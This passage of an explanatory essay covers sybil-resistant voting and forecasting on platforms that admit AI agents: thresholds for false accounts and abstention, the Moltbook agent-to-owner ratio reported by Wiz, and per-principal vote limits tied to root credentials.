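| 30% | more than 65% | more than 93% |
| One-third | more than 67% | impossible |

Once false accounts reach one-third, they can block every change, even one that all genuine voters support. The rule therefore helps an attacker who wants to prevent change, although it defends well against one who wants to force a change through.

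The platform also has to estimate σ. Shahaf and colleagues suggest examining a random sample of accounts, for example by looking at their social media profiles, but an AI agent can maintain a convincing profile for years. If the platform assumes σ is 5% when it is actually 15%, a proposal can pass with the support of only 44% of genuine voters.

Low turnout makes matters worse, because false accounts always vote. Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020), in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, measure both false accounts and abstainers as shares of everyone registered. They prove that a rule can protect the status quo and still allow genuine voters to change it only if

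3 × false share + 2 × abstaining share < 1.

If 10% of accounts are false, fewer than 35% of those registered can abstain in the worst case, where the absent voters may all have favoured the status quo. If people abstain at random, the condition is 3 × false share + abstaining share < 1, which means that false accounts must cast less than a third of the votes.

Meir and colleagues mention a participatory budgeting vote in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in which only 7.5% of about 64,000 eligible people took part. At that turnout, no rule could give both guarantees in the worst case, even with no false accounts. Nonvoters in a local vote probably differ somewhat from voters, so the true risk lies between the risks under the two conditions.

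The approach suits decisions about rules or budgets better than forecasts. A forecasting platform's only status quo is its previous forecast, and a rule that favoured it would make the platform slow to respond to real news.

### Agents that take part openly

On a platform that admits AI agents, the number of accounts one principal controls is what matters. Requiring proof that each account belongs to a different human would defeat the purpose of admitting agents.

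Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that became popular in January 2026, shows how far the number of accounts can exceed the number of people. Researchers at the security company Wiz found a badly configured database that anyone could read. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the site had 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. It didn't limit how fast people could register agents, so a short program could have added millions. People could also pose as agents, because the site didn't check whether an AI system had written a message.

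If each owner should have one vote, almost 99% of the votes available on Moltbook were surplus, far more than the one-third that Shahaf and colleagues' rule can withstand. The owner count may be too high, since one person could have registered as several owners. Large fleets of agents aren't evidence of an attack, and Wiz didn't report that anyone had used one to swing a vote.

A platform could limit each principal's influence without restricting how many agents they run. It could divide one vote among a principal's agents, so that an owner with 88 agents has the same total weight as an owner with one. In a forecast, it could average the predictions of each principal's agents before combining the results across principals. For quadratic voting, it would add up what all of a principal's agents spend before calculating the votes. Metaculus's limit of one prize-eligible bot per user is a simpler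 kind of limit per principal.

To enforce such limits, Reid and colleagues recommend giving each human at most one root credential and tying all of that person's agents to it, so that other participants can see when several agents have the same principal. A personhood credential could serve as the root, but its privacy rules would have to be adjusted so that the platform can link all of one principal's agents on its own site without learning who the principal is.

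Technical standards for agent credentials exist, but Reid and colleagues report that no widely trusted organisation issues the credentials. They compare this gap to the one Let's Encrypt filled for websites by giving out free security certificates. Credentials are also difficult to withdraw when no central service tells everyone that they are no longer valid. Issuers can make them expire quickly, but that is awkward for agents that run for months.

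Companies are harder to count than people. A business may have good reasons to run several agents, and it can create subsidiaries more easily than a person can register twice in a system that scans irises. A platform could count all subsidiaries and agents under the same ultimate owner as one principal, though ownership records are often incomplete. It could also let companies submit evidence and arguments but reserve votes for humans and their agents.

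Even with perfect limits per principal, agents that share a model aren't independent, so the platform also needs to know which model each agent uses. If a thousand people each run one agent on the same model, the platform can reasonably give their forecasts less combined weight than a thousand independent forecasts. But it shouldn't count those people as one voter on a matter of preference, because each of them has a right to a say.
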